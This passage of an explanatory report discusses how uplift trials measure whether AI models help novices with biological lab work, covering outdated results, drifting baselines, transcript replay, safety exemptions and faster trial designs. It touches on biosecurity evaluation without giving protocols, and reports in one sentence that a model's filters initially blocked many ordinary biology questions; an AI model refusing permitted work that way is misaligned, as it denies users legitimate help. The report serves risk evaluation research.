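The models also changed while the trial was running. The AI group got at least one of the four frontier models that Luca Righetti counts in his post for METR. They had that model, GPT-5, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the group got each new model on the same day, so the comparison with the control arm remained fair. But because the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models, it can't show how much GPT-5 contributed.

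*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study. Doing so would have made it clearer which models Hong and colleagues' result applied to, but those models would have been even older by publication. They accepted a less clearly defined treatment to keep the models more current, which seems reasonable for a trial meant to inform decisions about risk. For calibration, a fixed version would have been better, because researchers could have paired its test score with the uplift measured for that version.

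### What the index can't show

The index can show that a trial's models are no longer the best, but not how much more people would gain from better ones. In Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial, people using Opus 4 scored 21 percentage points higher than people using Sonnet 4, though the two models are 0.7 points apart on the index, well within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Opus 4.5 on the index, but its users wrote worse plans for reconstructing a virus. These trials were small, and the second result may be due to chance. Still, they give no reason to think that a point on the index corresponds to a fixed amount of uplift.

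After learning the Active Site results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues typically expected novices to do only slightly better if the trial were repeated in 2026, even with newer models.

### How old published evidence usually is

The Active Site trial was not unusually slow. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that tested generative AI models and appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model named in a study was typically 281 days old, or about nine months, when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family, but only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor.

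Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of tasks and publication types, so they aren't a random sample and the figures can't show how common the problem is. Nobody else checked the coding, and Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to help with the search and calculations.

By Iacono's measure, the Active Site trial was fairly up to date, because GPT-5 was 195 days old at publication. But the measure counts only the newest model in a study, even if participants barely used it. The o3 model, which participants had from the first day, was 308 days old when the results came out.

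*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit, measured the gap in capability instead of days. It compared the models tested in academic papers with the best ones available at the time of testing. The median gap across 12,668 papers was about 10 points on the Epoch index. But most papers don't report when they tested their models, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that reported a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.5 points. Those papers may also be more careful than most in other ways, so the typical gap is uncertain.

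The Active Site trial did much better on this measure, since its participants started with models less than half a point behind the best. Its results became dated mainly because running the trial and publishing the results took time.

Gringras and Salahshoor, like Iacono, warn in their audit against treating an old finding as false. Iacono points out that a 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence about the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if its authors claim too much.

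The problem arises when someone applies a result from a particular model to AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they studied do this. Hong and colleagues avoided it by putting "Mid-2025" in their paper's title, but anyone who cites the trial as showing that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory leaves out that date.

### Which findings last

Iacono proposes sorting findings by how quickly they go out of date. Claims about what current models can do are the most likely to change with the next release. Patterns of error may persist even when scores rise, and findings about people and institutions often last longest. Nobody has tested this scheme, but it is useful for dividing up the results of an uplift trial.

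A trial's estimate of how much the models helped is the first of its results to go out of date, and a finding of little uplift should go out of date sooner than a finding of large uplift. If a trial showed that a model tripled novices' success, later models with their safeguards off would probably help at least as much, because developers rarely make their best models less capable. A finding that models barely helped might not hold for the next release. In the Active Site trial, the upper limit of 2.62 on the uplift ratio for a typical task is the figure least likely to hold for a newer model, although it is the one a developer would most like to apply.

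The control arm's success rate should stay valid longer because it doesn't depend on any model. Righetti considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do. The rate for the core tasks was 6.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14%, which excludes both the 30% virologists had forecast and the 18.8% the researchers had assumed in planning.

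A reliable baseline makes later results easier to interpret. Suppose a future trial finds that models raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. If 6.6% succeed without models, that gain more than triples the rate, to about 22%, but if 30% do, it raises the rate by only half, to 45%.

The difficulty of the tasks should last too, because new AI models don't change the underlying biology. Researchers planning another trial now know that novices find assembling DNA much harder than growing cells, and that eight weeks is too short for most of them to finish the core tasks. In the control arm, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so researchers could balance the groups on this ability.

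Errors fall somewhere in between. Some were made by the models in the trial, which recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools trained for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences. People's own mistakes, such as leaving out an important fact or trusting a plausible answer, probably persist for longer. But some of these depend on the product, since few people would fail to share a photograph if the model prompted them to.

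### Why the baseline drifts

Even the control arm's success rate will go out of date. Hong and colleagues kept the control arm from seeing the AI summaries that search engines show with their results. Someone who looks up a laboratory problem today may get an answer from AI without opening a chatbot. The trial's 6.6% therefore measures success when searching without AI summaries, which fewer and fewer people do.

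Researchers could let future control arms see these summaries, which would match the access people really have. But the baseline would rise as the summaries improved, and the measured uplift from chatbots could shrink even while AI as a whole helped people more. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Suppose 6% of novices succeed without any AI, and 9%, 13.5% and 20% succeed with three successive generations of models. If the control arm in each trial uses the previous generation (or no AI, in the first trial), the uplift ratio will be about 1.5 in every trial. But the third generation more than triples the success rate compared with having no AI.

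OpenAI defines its High threshold relative to the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes trials from different years comparable, but it becomes harder to reproduce as AI spreads into ordinary software. People in the control arm can also cheat more easily than patients in a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug elsewhere. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but the problem could grow as people come to rely on AI for everyday work.

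A trial result can go out of date even if the developer never changes the model, because users change too. A student who joins a similar trial in 2028 may have been using chatbots since secondary school, and may be better at describing a problem or spotting a bad answer. The same model could then produce more uplift than it did in 2025.

There is little evidence yet on how large this effect is. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that previous experience with language models changed how much the models helped people grow cells. But they could check this for only one task, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Students who are used to asking AI might also do worse without it, which would lower the control arm's success rate.

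### What researchers do about it

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was running, and first published the interviews in March 2026. They identified nine problems with uplift studies and judged only one, models changing during a study, to be specific to language models. Researchers in other fields also struggle to apply old results to new circumstances, but AI researchers have to do it more often.

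One researcher was preparing a cybersecurity experiment when the model began refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed. The earlier version was no longer available. In a three-month study, an unnoticed update like this could make early and late results impossible to compare. Another researcher said reviewers treated a study like a benchmark and asked for results from a different model, which would have meant recruiting a new group of people.

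A third researcher thought that trials often fail to separate how well people can use a model today from how well they could use it after a few years of practice. A short trial with inexperienced users measures the first and may underestimate the second, which matters more for safety.

Researchers deal with some of this by measuring participants' experience with AI, training them before the trial or spreading experienced users evenly between the groups. These steps make it clearer which users a result applies to. The interviewees also want researchers to report exactly what the control group could use, so that later readers can tell whether the comparison still makes sense.

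A model's developer controls whether it stays unchanged. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and give researchers secure access to saved copies. Researchers could then also include an old model in a later trial. If it helped the new participants more than it had helped the original ones, the model couldn't be the reason, and researchers could look for changes in the users or in how they ran the trial.

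## Can the uplift of a new model be estimated without a new trial?

Researchers can reuse part of an old trial to study a new model. In the Active Site trial, participants typed thousands of questions into chatbots, and the organisers kept the conversations and the participants' laboratory notebooks. In transcript replay, researchers put such questions to a newer model and grade its answers. This needs no new participants, and it uses questions that novices actually asked, including badly worded ones. The alternative, predicting uplift from benchmark scores by regression, requires trials of many more models than anyone has run.

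### Where the novices went wrong

To learn from a replay, researchers first need to know which questions mattered. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial that looked closely at DNA assembly, the one task on which people with models had done worse than the control arm. Before assembling anything in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. The team picked this decision because every later step depended on it, they expected models to get it right if given enough context, and the outcome was fairly easy to verify from the notebooks.

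The original analysis had made the decision look easy. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to produce the right DNA, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what they had used in their last attempt:

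| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-three people used the right pieces, and 29 of them also used the right method. Under the new coding, 31 people failed because of a choice they could have made at a desk, and 17 failed because of the laboratory work itself. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding had implied a success rate of only 21% (12 of 56) for the hands-on part.

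Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41%. The true rate may be lower, because someone who chose correctly, failed in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen wrongly. If five of the 31 people counted as choosing wrongly had done that, the rate would be 12 out of 34, or 35%. The 41% figure could also be too low, because someone who found the right combination in the last week may have had time for only one attempt.

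The recoding shows what participants did, which isn't always what a model advised. The transcripts confirm that the models often gave wrong advice, but some participants may have received the right answer and ignored it.

### Putting the old questions to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled low-quality prompts much worse. In their illustration, a 2026 model recommends the right pieces and method where a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong ones. They therefore conclude that a future trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

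The finding about low-quality prompts may matter more than the improvement on clear ones. As an invented example, suppose 60% of novices' questions are clear and 40% are vague. An old model answers 70% of the clear questions and 20% of the vague ones correctly, so novices get a correct answer 50% of the time. A new model answers 90% and 80% correctly, which raises the overall rate to 86%. A benchmark of clear questions would show an improvement of 20 points, while the improvement for novices would be 36 points. Replay could detect the gain on vague questions that such a benchmark would miss.

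Replay works best for decisions like this one, where a grader can check the answer. It would be much harder to use for growing cells, where a participant might have asked why a sample looked odd without uploading a photograph, so that a grader couldn't tell what the right answer was. Results from the DNA decision may exaggerate how much models have improved across the trial's tasks as a whole, because the team chose a decision on which they expected models to do well.

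There is also a problem with any conversation longer than one message. A participant's second question was a response to the old model's first answer. If the new model gives a different answer, the second question may no longer make sense. Researchers have three ways around this, none of them perfect:

- They can replay only the opening message. This keeps the test clean but leaves out the back-and-forth in which people often supply missing facts.
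- They can give the new model the old conversation up to some point, including the old model's answers, and ask it to continue. This tests whether the new model notices earlier mistakes, but its own users might never have been in that position.
- They can let a simulated user continue the conversation. The result then depends on whether the simulator behaves like a novice, which untrained simulators have tended not to do.

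A response that asks for more information is particularly hard to grade. If the question was too vague to answer, asking was right, but a grader looking for the correct pieces would mark the response as a failure. Replay might then show no improvement for a model that would have helped the real participant a lot.

The DNA decision will also become less useful as a test. The reanalysis explains which choices were correct, so models trained after November 2026 may have read the answer. Researchers could keep some questions from the next trial unpublished to avoid this.

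The replay method could be tested with existing data. Researchers could give GPT-4o the questions that Llama's users asked in Chang and colleagues' ChatBench study, grade its answers, and see whether the grades predict how well GPT-4o's own users did. GPT-4o by itself led Llama by 25 points on the free-text test, but its users led Llama's users by only 5 to 9 points. If replay predicted a lead close to 25 points, it would be missing most of what determines whether a good answer leads to a user's success.

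### How many more people would have succeeded?

The recoded figures allow a rough projection. Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and that 12 in 29 still succeeded in the laboratory. Then

$$60\times\frac{12}{29}\approx 25$$

people would have succeeded instead of 12. That is 32% of the 77, compared with 18% of the control arm. The uplift ratio for assembling DNA would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85.

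It helps to write the projection in a form that separates what we know from what we are guessing. The 12 successes stay as they are, and the guess concerns the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method:

$$N=12+31\,a\,s$$

Here $N$ is the number of successes, $a$ is the chance that one of these 31 people would get correct advice from a newer model and follow it, and $s$ is the chance that they would then succeed in the laboratory. The projection of 25 sets $a$ to 1 and $s$ to 12/29. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

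| Assumption about the people who went wrong | Successes out of 77 | Success rate (%) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow correct advice; 41% then succeed | 25 | 32 | 1.75 |
| 70% follow correct advice; 41% of them succeed | 21 | 27 | 1.5 |
| All follow correct advice; 21% then succeed | 18 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 70% follow correct advice; 21% of them succeed | 16 | 21 | 1.2 |

The most doubtful assumption is that the 31 would have done as well in the laboratory as the 29. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or quicker to learn, which would also have helped them with the hands-on work. If so, $s$ is below 41%. But if luck mostly determined whether a model gave someone the right answer, the two groups would be similar and 41% would be a fair guess.

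The trial's data could help decide between these explanations, because both groups also tried to grow cells, which didn't depend on choosing DNA. If the 31 did as well as the 29 on that task, the projection would be more believable. If they did much worse, researchers could lower $s$ accordingly.

Even if the groups were equally skilled, 29 people are too few to measure the success rate precisely. The 95% interval around 41% runs from about 26% to 59%, which gives between 20 and 30 successes if everyone follows correct advice.

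The projection leaves out the extra practice time that better advice would have given people. Someone who got the right answer in the first week would have had more weeks to practise the laboratory work. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, three attempts would give a 49% chance of at least one success. The projection also leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials, some of whom might have started if a model had made the task less confusing. If all 17 had started and 41% of them had succeeded too, the total would be 32.

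Whichever figure is right, it describes only one of the three core tasks, and only four of Active Site's participants with models completed all three. If correct advice doubled every participant's chance of assembling DNA, about eight, or 10% of the group, would complete all three. A trial of the same size probably couldn't distinguish that from the 6.6% in the control arm.

Virus production, also a core task, sets a firmer limit. About 14 of the 77 participants succeeded at it. Participants did the tasks separately, so failing to assemble the DNA didn't stop anyone from trying to produce a virus. Even if a new model had made everyone succeed at DNA assembly, no more than about 14 people could have completed all three tasks unless it had also helped with virus production. The same model might well help there too, but we can't estimate how much from the evidence on DNA assembly.

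The projection is therefore most useful for planning. It suggests that the DNA task is worth repeating with newer models, because an effect could be large enough to matter. It also helps estimate how large the trial would have to be. If the true success rates were 32% and 18%, a trial with about 77 people in each arm would have only an even chance of finding a significant difference.

### When one model can rely on another's result

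A developer doesn't need to estimate a model's uplift if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. European rules include this kind of argument. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter of safety commitments for developers, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

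Companies that sign the code have to ensure that independent outside evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to another one, and describes these conditions:

- The other model must already have been shown to comply with the code.
- The two models must perform comparably on benchmarks.
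- They must also be similar in other characteristics, such as their architecture.

The company may then skip the outside evaluation. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies are also exempt from publishing summaries of their safety framework and model report for models that are "similarly safe or safer". METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks includes a section on such models.

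The code deals with a model's risks as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to uplift. Suppose a trial has shown that an old model's uplift, $u_{\text{old}}$, is below a dangerous level $L$. If a new model is weaker in every way that matters to users, then

$$u_{\text{new}}\le u_{\text{old}}<L$$

and the new model is below the dangerous level too. If the new model is stronger, the first inequality turns round. We then know that $u_{\text{new}}$ is at least as large as $u_{\text{old}}$, which is no help, because it could be just above the old value or far above $L$. A trial that found 4 points of uplift from a strong model is good evidence about a weaker one, but it can't show whether a stronger one gives 5 points or 30.

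If a trial finds that a model gives dangerous uplift, a stronger model with the same safeguards would probably help at least as much. A developer can therefore use an old trial to clear a weaker model or to warn about a stronger one, but not to clear a stronger one, which is what developers most often want to do.

The argument is still useful for the many models below the frontier, such as smaller and cheaper versions of a flagship. If a small model released in 2026 did worse than o3 on every relevant test, its developer could reasonably rely on the Active Site trial, within the limits of that trial's result. The argument doesn't work for GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger than any model the participants used.

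Whether two models look similar depends largely on which benchmarks the developer compares. Claude Opus 4 helped people much more than Sonnet 4 did in Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial, although the two are almost level on Epoch AI's general index. A developer relying on that index might have called them similar and tested only Sonnet 4. Comparing them on the virology tests would have prevented this mistake, but comparing them only on the weapons questions, where they tied, would not have.

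A comparison also needs enough questions. If two models both score 50% on a test of 300 questions, and their errors are unrelated, a standard one-sided 95% test can't rule out that the new model is nearly 7 points better. The margin is smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. But "no significant difference" on a short test is poor evidence that two models are equally helpful, since almost any two models of roughly the same strength would get that result.

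Small differences can also add up. Suppose a developer accepts a model that scores 2 points higher than its predecessor, then uses the new model as the reference for the next one. After five such releases, the latest model scores 10 points higher than the one tested in the trial, although no single increase looked important. The developer can avoid this by always comparing new models with the one tested in the trial.

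The two models' safeguards have to match too, if the conclusion is about the help that ordinary users will get. A trial of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on couldn't show that GPT-Rosalind-6 is safe, because GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights but refuses far fewer biology questions.

According to the encyclopedia article, the information needed for a comparison is typically available only for models from the same company. That limits how far companies can share the cost of a trial. The problem is worse for the Active Site trial, because participants used a mix of models from three companies, and no single company knows the architecture of all the models.

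A developer could make these comparisons more convincing by replaying the trial participants' questions to both the old model and the new one, and having experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the new model gave no better advice on any important decision, even in reply to vague questions, that would be stronger evidence that uplift hadn't increased than similar exam scores would be. The developer would still have to check for abilities that the old questions didn't test, such as running a laboratory robot or completing a long task without supervision.

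### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When a new model is more capable than any tested in a trial, someone has to judge how much the extra capability affects uplift. Developers already do this informally. Expert elicitation makes the judgement explicit by asking specialists for probabilities and recording their reasons.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk, tried this for cyberattacks in a 2025 pilot study. It gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, and asked them to estimate probabilities from it. The benchmark shows which challenges a model can solve, and the experts have to judge what that means for an attacker who uses the model.

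A biology study of this kind could break an attack or a laboratory project into steps. For each step, experts would estimate how likely a particular type of person is to succeed without a model, and then with a model that has a given benchmark result. They would first answer separately, so that a confident colleague couldn't sway them, and then compare their reasons and revise their answers. The researchers would combine the final estimates, often by taking the median, and report how much they varied.

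The spread can be very large because small disagreements about each step multiply. Suppose a project has four steps. An expert who gives each step a 50% chance of success puts overall success at about 6%, while one who gives each step 70% puts it at 24%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of about four, though neither would find the other's estimate for any single step outrageous. Uplift compounds in the same way. A model that raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the chance of overall success, and one that raises it to 70% nearly quadruples it.

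Multiplying the estimates for each step also gives the wrong result if experts treat the steps as independent. In the Active Site trial, the success rates of people with models on the three core tasks multiply to about 2%, but 5.2% of them completed all three. People who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others, so experts should estimate each step for someone who has already completed the previous ones, which is harder.

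The best evidence of real disagreement about biology comes from forecasts of the Active Site result, in which the virologists' median for novices with models was two and a half times the superforecasters'. Parry and colleagues found that the range of respondents' forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This is only partly reassuring. The results gave people a good reason to change their minds, but seeing other people's forecasts can also make a group agree on a wrong answer. A study could separate the two effects by showing half the experts the results and the other half one another's forecasts.

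The experts' estimates are hard to check outside a trial, because attacks are rare. Researchers can test the experts' judgement by also asking them questions that a trial will answer, such as how many novices out of 100 will grow cells successfully with a certain model. They must collect the answers before the trial's results are known. Experts who do well on several such questions deserve more weight on the ones that can't be checked, though predicting novices' laboratory work well doesn't guarantee good judgement about attackers.

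One trial can check forecasts about several tasks, but these checks aren't independent. If the participants turn out to be less skilled than everyone expected, an expert who was pessimistic for the wrong reasons will look right about every task. Forecasts for different models in the same trial would be more informative, because all the models would be compared with the same control arm's success rate and the experts would have to predict which models helped more.

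Researchers can also check how much benchmark results affect experts' answers. They could describe the same scenario to two randomly chosen groups of experts, but tell one group that the model scores 30% on a virology test and the other that it scores 60%. If both groups gave the same probability of success, the experts would be relying on their general impression of AI. If the second group gave a much higher probability, the difference would show how much uplift the experts expect from the extra 30 points, although only trials could show whether they were right.

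Experts might do better with narrower questions based on replay. In the projection for assembling DNA, the main unknown is how many of the 31 people who went wrong would have succeeded in the laboratory if they had made the right choices. Someone who has taught beginners has probably watched many attempt similar work and could give an informed estimate. A trial with newer models could then test that estimate by recording each participant's choices and whether the experiment worked.

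## Can human trials keep pace with model releases?

Only another trial can measure how much newer models help novices in the laboratory, and the Active Site trial took more than a year. Luca Righetti doesn't think anyone could run one for every release. In his METR post, he proposes thorough trials about twice a year, perhaps more often later, with several models in each. Developers would still run automated tests on every new model, and the trials would help check whether those tests were a good guide. If decision-makers ever need constant evidence, he suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out.

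### Two trials a year

Two trials a year could produce enough data to relate test scores to uplift fairly quickly, but only if each model has its own group of participants. If participants in every trial chose from a shared menu of models, as Active Site's did, each trial would produce one data point, and collecting ten would take five years. Testing three models per trial in separate groups would produce twelve in two years. Righetti points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it is easy to give participants one more model. But each extra group would need its own participants, about 77 if it were as large as Active Site's.

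The results would still arrive late. Active Site's results came out almost eight months after its first session. If a new trial started every six months and each took about eight months to report, results for a model released just after one trial started would arrive about 14 months later. Righetti thinks teams can work faster now that they have learned how to run these studies, and researchers could show developers early results confidentially.

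Righetti's proposal therefore depends on developers being able to reverse the release to a meaningful degree. A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can tighten the model's safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if a release can't be rolled back, if the stakes between trials are too high or if the next trial is too far away.

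Open-weight models are the clearest case of a release that can't be rolled back, because anyone can download them and the developer can't retrieve the copies. Users can also retrain them to stop refusing requests. Trial results that arrive after the release can only inform decisions about the next model. Trials of closed models could still help if open models were well behind, because finding little uplift from a stronger model suggests that a weaker one would also provide little. But the closed models' lead may be too short for this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the gap has narrowed considerably, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

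Even for a closed model, the developer needs to have the stronger safeguards ready. Righetti thinks the recent filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that started building them only after a worrying trial result would add those months to the delay. He wants companies to build safeguards early and improve them in use. Companies can adjust filters after release. According to Hindustan Times, the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 initially blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. A company should also be able to tighten filters after release, though this wouldn't remove advice that someone has already saved.

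### Platform trials

Medical researchers use platform trials to test a stream of new treatments. A standing protocol sets out who can take part, what the researchers measure and how they analyse it. Several treatments share a control arm, and researchers can drop one treatment or add another without starting a new trial. RECOVERY, a British trial of covid-19 treatments, opened in March 2020. By June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen, and that hydroxychloroquine didn't help hospital patients. It then tested other treatments.

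Researchers could run Righetti's continuous trial as a platform trial of AI models. New participants might start every month, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of the current models or to the control arm. They would add a new model when its developer provided it and drop an old one when they had enough data on it. The same staff could run the same tasks for years, and an ethics board could review the main protocol once and then review only changes to it.

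Sharing a control arm saves a lot of participants. Suppose researchers want to compare each of four models with no model, using 100 people in each group. Four separate trials would need 800 people, but a single trial with five groups would need only 500. They can save a little more by making the control arm larger than the other groups, because every comparison uses it. If people's results vary about as much in every group, the variance of an estimated difference is proportional to

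$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{model}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

This comes to 0.02 with either 100 people in each group or 75 people per model and 150 in the control arm (450 in total).

These savings depend on testing the models at the same time. If the four models entered one after another and each needed 100 new controls, the total would be back to 800. Researchers would then be tempted to reuse last year's control arm, which can be misleading because the participants may come from a different course, the staff may have become better at explaining the tasks, and search engines may have improved.

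For example, suppose that last year 20% of people succeeded without a model and 30% succeeded with model A. This year, 44% succeed with a new model, B. Compared with last year's unaided group, B's uplift is 24 percentage points. But 38% of a new group given model A this year also succeed. Model A hasn't changed, so something else has raised success by 8 points. If unaided success has also risen by 8 points, 28% of people would succeed without a model this year, and B's uplift is only 16 points.

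Keeping an old model in the trial is therefore a useful check, but it can't replace a current control arm. People may have done better with model A because they had become better at using AI. In that case, unaided success might still be 20%, so B's uplift would be 24 points and the correction would have understated it by a third.

A trial that never closes also tempts researchers to keep checking the results until something looks significant. If they test the data five times at the usual 5% level as it comes in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. They can avoid this by scheduling the tests in advance and using a stricter significance level for each one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* already recommends a 0.5% level for new causal claims. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at that level takes about 70% more participants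 than at the 5% level, which makes a fast trial harder to run.

### When people refuse to work without AI

An up-to-date trial needs a control group willing to work without AI, and METR has found that such people can be hard to recruit. Its first experiment with experienced open-source software developers used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI tools made them 20% slower. In August 2025, METR started a new experiment with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why the new experiment didn't produce a reliable answer.

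The main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably made the estimated speed-up too low. The developers who refuse are likely to be those who expect to gain most from AI.

Suppose 100 developers each have a ten-hour job. With AI, half would finish in five hours and half in nine, so AI would save 30% of the group's time. If 40 of the 50 who benefit most refuse to join a trial, AI would save the remaining 60 only about 17% of their time. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the people who refused aren't in either group.

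METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks this contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause (METR, 2026). It warns that the experiment probably missed the most active users of AI, and expects the problem to get worse as models improve. A standing trial also has a reason to keep pay steady, since a change could affect who takes part.

Two other problems affected the measurements. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long they had spent on any one task. Some also chose different kinds of task when they had agents, picking ones that agents do well. Setting everyone the same task avoids the second problem but not the first.

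Biology trials will probably face some of the same difficulties. A novice who has never worked in a laboratory has no AI-assisted routine to give up, but a trained biologist may use a model every day. Those who refuse to stop for several weeks could be the ones who have learned to get the most from it, and a safety trial most needs to include them. Higher pay and shorter tasks would help but might not attract everyone.

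Researchers can also study people who keep using AI as normal. METR's *Notas de investigación* describes how Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, to try to estimate their productivity gains. But researchers doing this kind of study have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and Deng's method aims only for an upper limit on the gain.

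### Comparing two models

In METR's next design, everyone used a model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Participants all had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and eight hours of active working time.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up. It published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its full research posts.

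The 1.8 compares how long each group needed to reach the same result. It doesn't mean that Fable 5 users made the script 1.8 times faster than Opus 4.6 users did. If progress slows down, a small difference in results can become a large difference in time. Suppose Opus 4.6 users had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. Fable 5 users who reached 52% after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, although they were only 2 percentage points ahead then. Reporting hourly results would make the comparison easier to interpret.

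This design suits a short release schedule. If enough people were ready to start, a team could run a trial of a one-day task within a week, and a computer could time the scripts without expert graders. Leaving out the unaided group also reduces the number of people needed. A trial of 200 people, with 100 for each model, compares two models as precisely as a trial of 300 that includes an unaided group of 100. Nobody has to work without AI, although people assigned the older model might still drop out in disappointment.

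But the 1.8 shows only how the two models compare with each other. If $T$ is the time a person would need without AI to match the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour result, the speed-ups compared with no AI are $T/8$ for Opus 4.6 and $T/4.4$ for Fable 5. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T/4.4}{T/8}=\frac{8}{4.4}\approx 1.8$$

and $T$ cancels out. If an unaided person would also need eight hours, Opus 4.6 gives no help and Fable 5 gives a speed-up of 1.8. If an unaided person would need 40 hours, the speed-ups are 5 and about 9. The pilot's result would be the same in both cases.

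For calibration, comparing models can show how much uplift rises with test scores. On a fitted line $u=a+bx$, where $x$ is a model's score and $u$ its uplift, the difference in uplift between two models is

$$(a+bx_2)-(a+bx_1)=b(x_2-x_1)$$

so comparisons between models can provide an estimate of the slope $b$, but not of the intercept $a$. A developer that only wants to know whether a new model is more helpful than the last one doesn't need $a$. A developer that has to keep uplift below 10 percentage points does.

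One compromise would be to compare models at every release but include an unaided group only once or twice a year. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift by adding the gains since the last full trial to the uplift measured in that trial. But those gains would be measured in later participants, so the estimate would have the same weakness as one that used last year's control arm. Errors would also accumulate with each comparison.

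The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a cheap way to measure how much each new model speeds people up. Researchers would estimate how long a fixed set of programming tasks would take people without AI, then time people doing them with the latest agent. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would take 80 hours without AI. It estimates that testing a new model on 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that for experts in a valuable field.

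The weak point is the estimate of 80 hours. If the true figure were 40, the calculated speed-up would be twice the real one. The error would cancel out when comparing two models on the same task, so this method has the same strength and weakness as METR's pilot. The researchers would also need different engineers for each model, because anyone repeating a task will do it faster. With small samples, differences in skill between engineers would then add noise. The post suggests giving each task to two or three people for a better estimate.

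### What short tasks miss

A model can speed up a day's work a lot without speeding up the whole project much. Suppose a laboratory project takes 100 hours, of which 20 are desk work and 80 are at the bench. If a model makes the desk work 1.8 times as fast, it saves about 9 hours, and the whole project is only 1.1 times as fast. A developer who applied the result of a one-day trial of desk work to the whole project would greatly overestimate the speed-up.

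Short tasks can also make a model look less useful than it is. In eight hours, people have little time to learn what a model does well or to recover from a bad plan. Someone who uses it for eight weeks may learn to send it photographs or to check its advice before running an experiment based on it. A one-day trial that gave participants practice beforehand would capture some of this learning, but it couldn't show whether they would keep going after a month of failed experiments.

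Measuring active working time also leaves out the hours an agent can work while its user does something else. A model could therefore halve the active hours on a project without finishing it any sooner. Active hours may matter most to a company paying researchers, but total time may matter more to someone with a deadline or an attacker who wants to finish before being caught.

A short human trial is therefore another proxy, and researchers would have to check it against longer ones. They could give the same two models to one set of people for a day and to another set for eight weeks. If, across several pairs of models, the one that helped more in the short trial also helped more in the long one, developers could trust short trials more.

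### The case for watching people work

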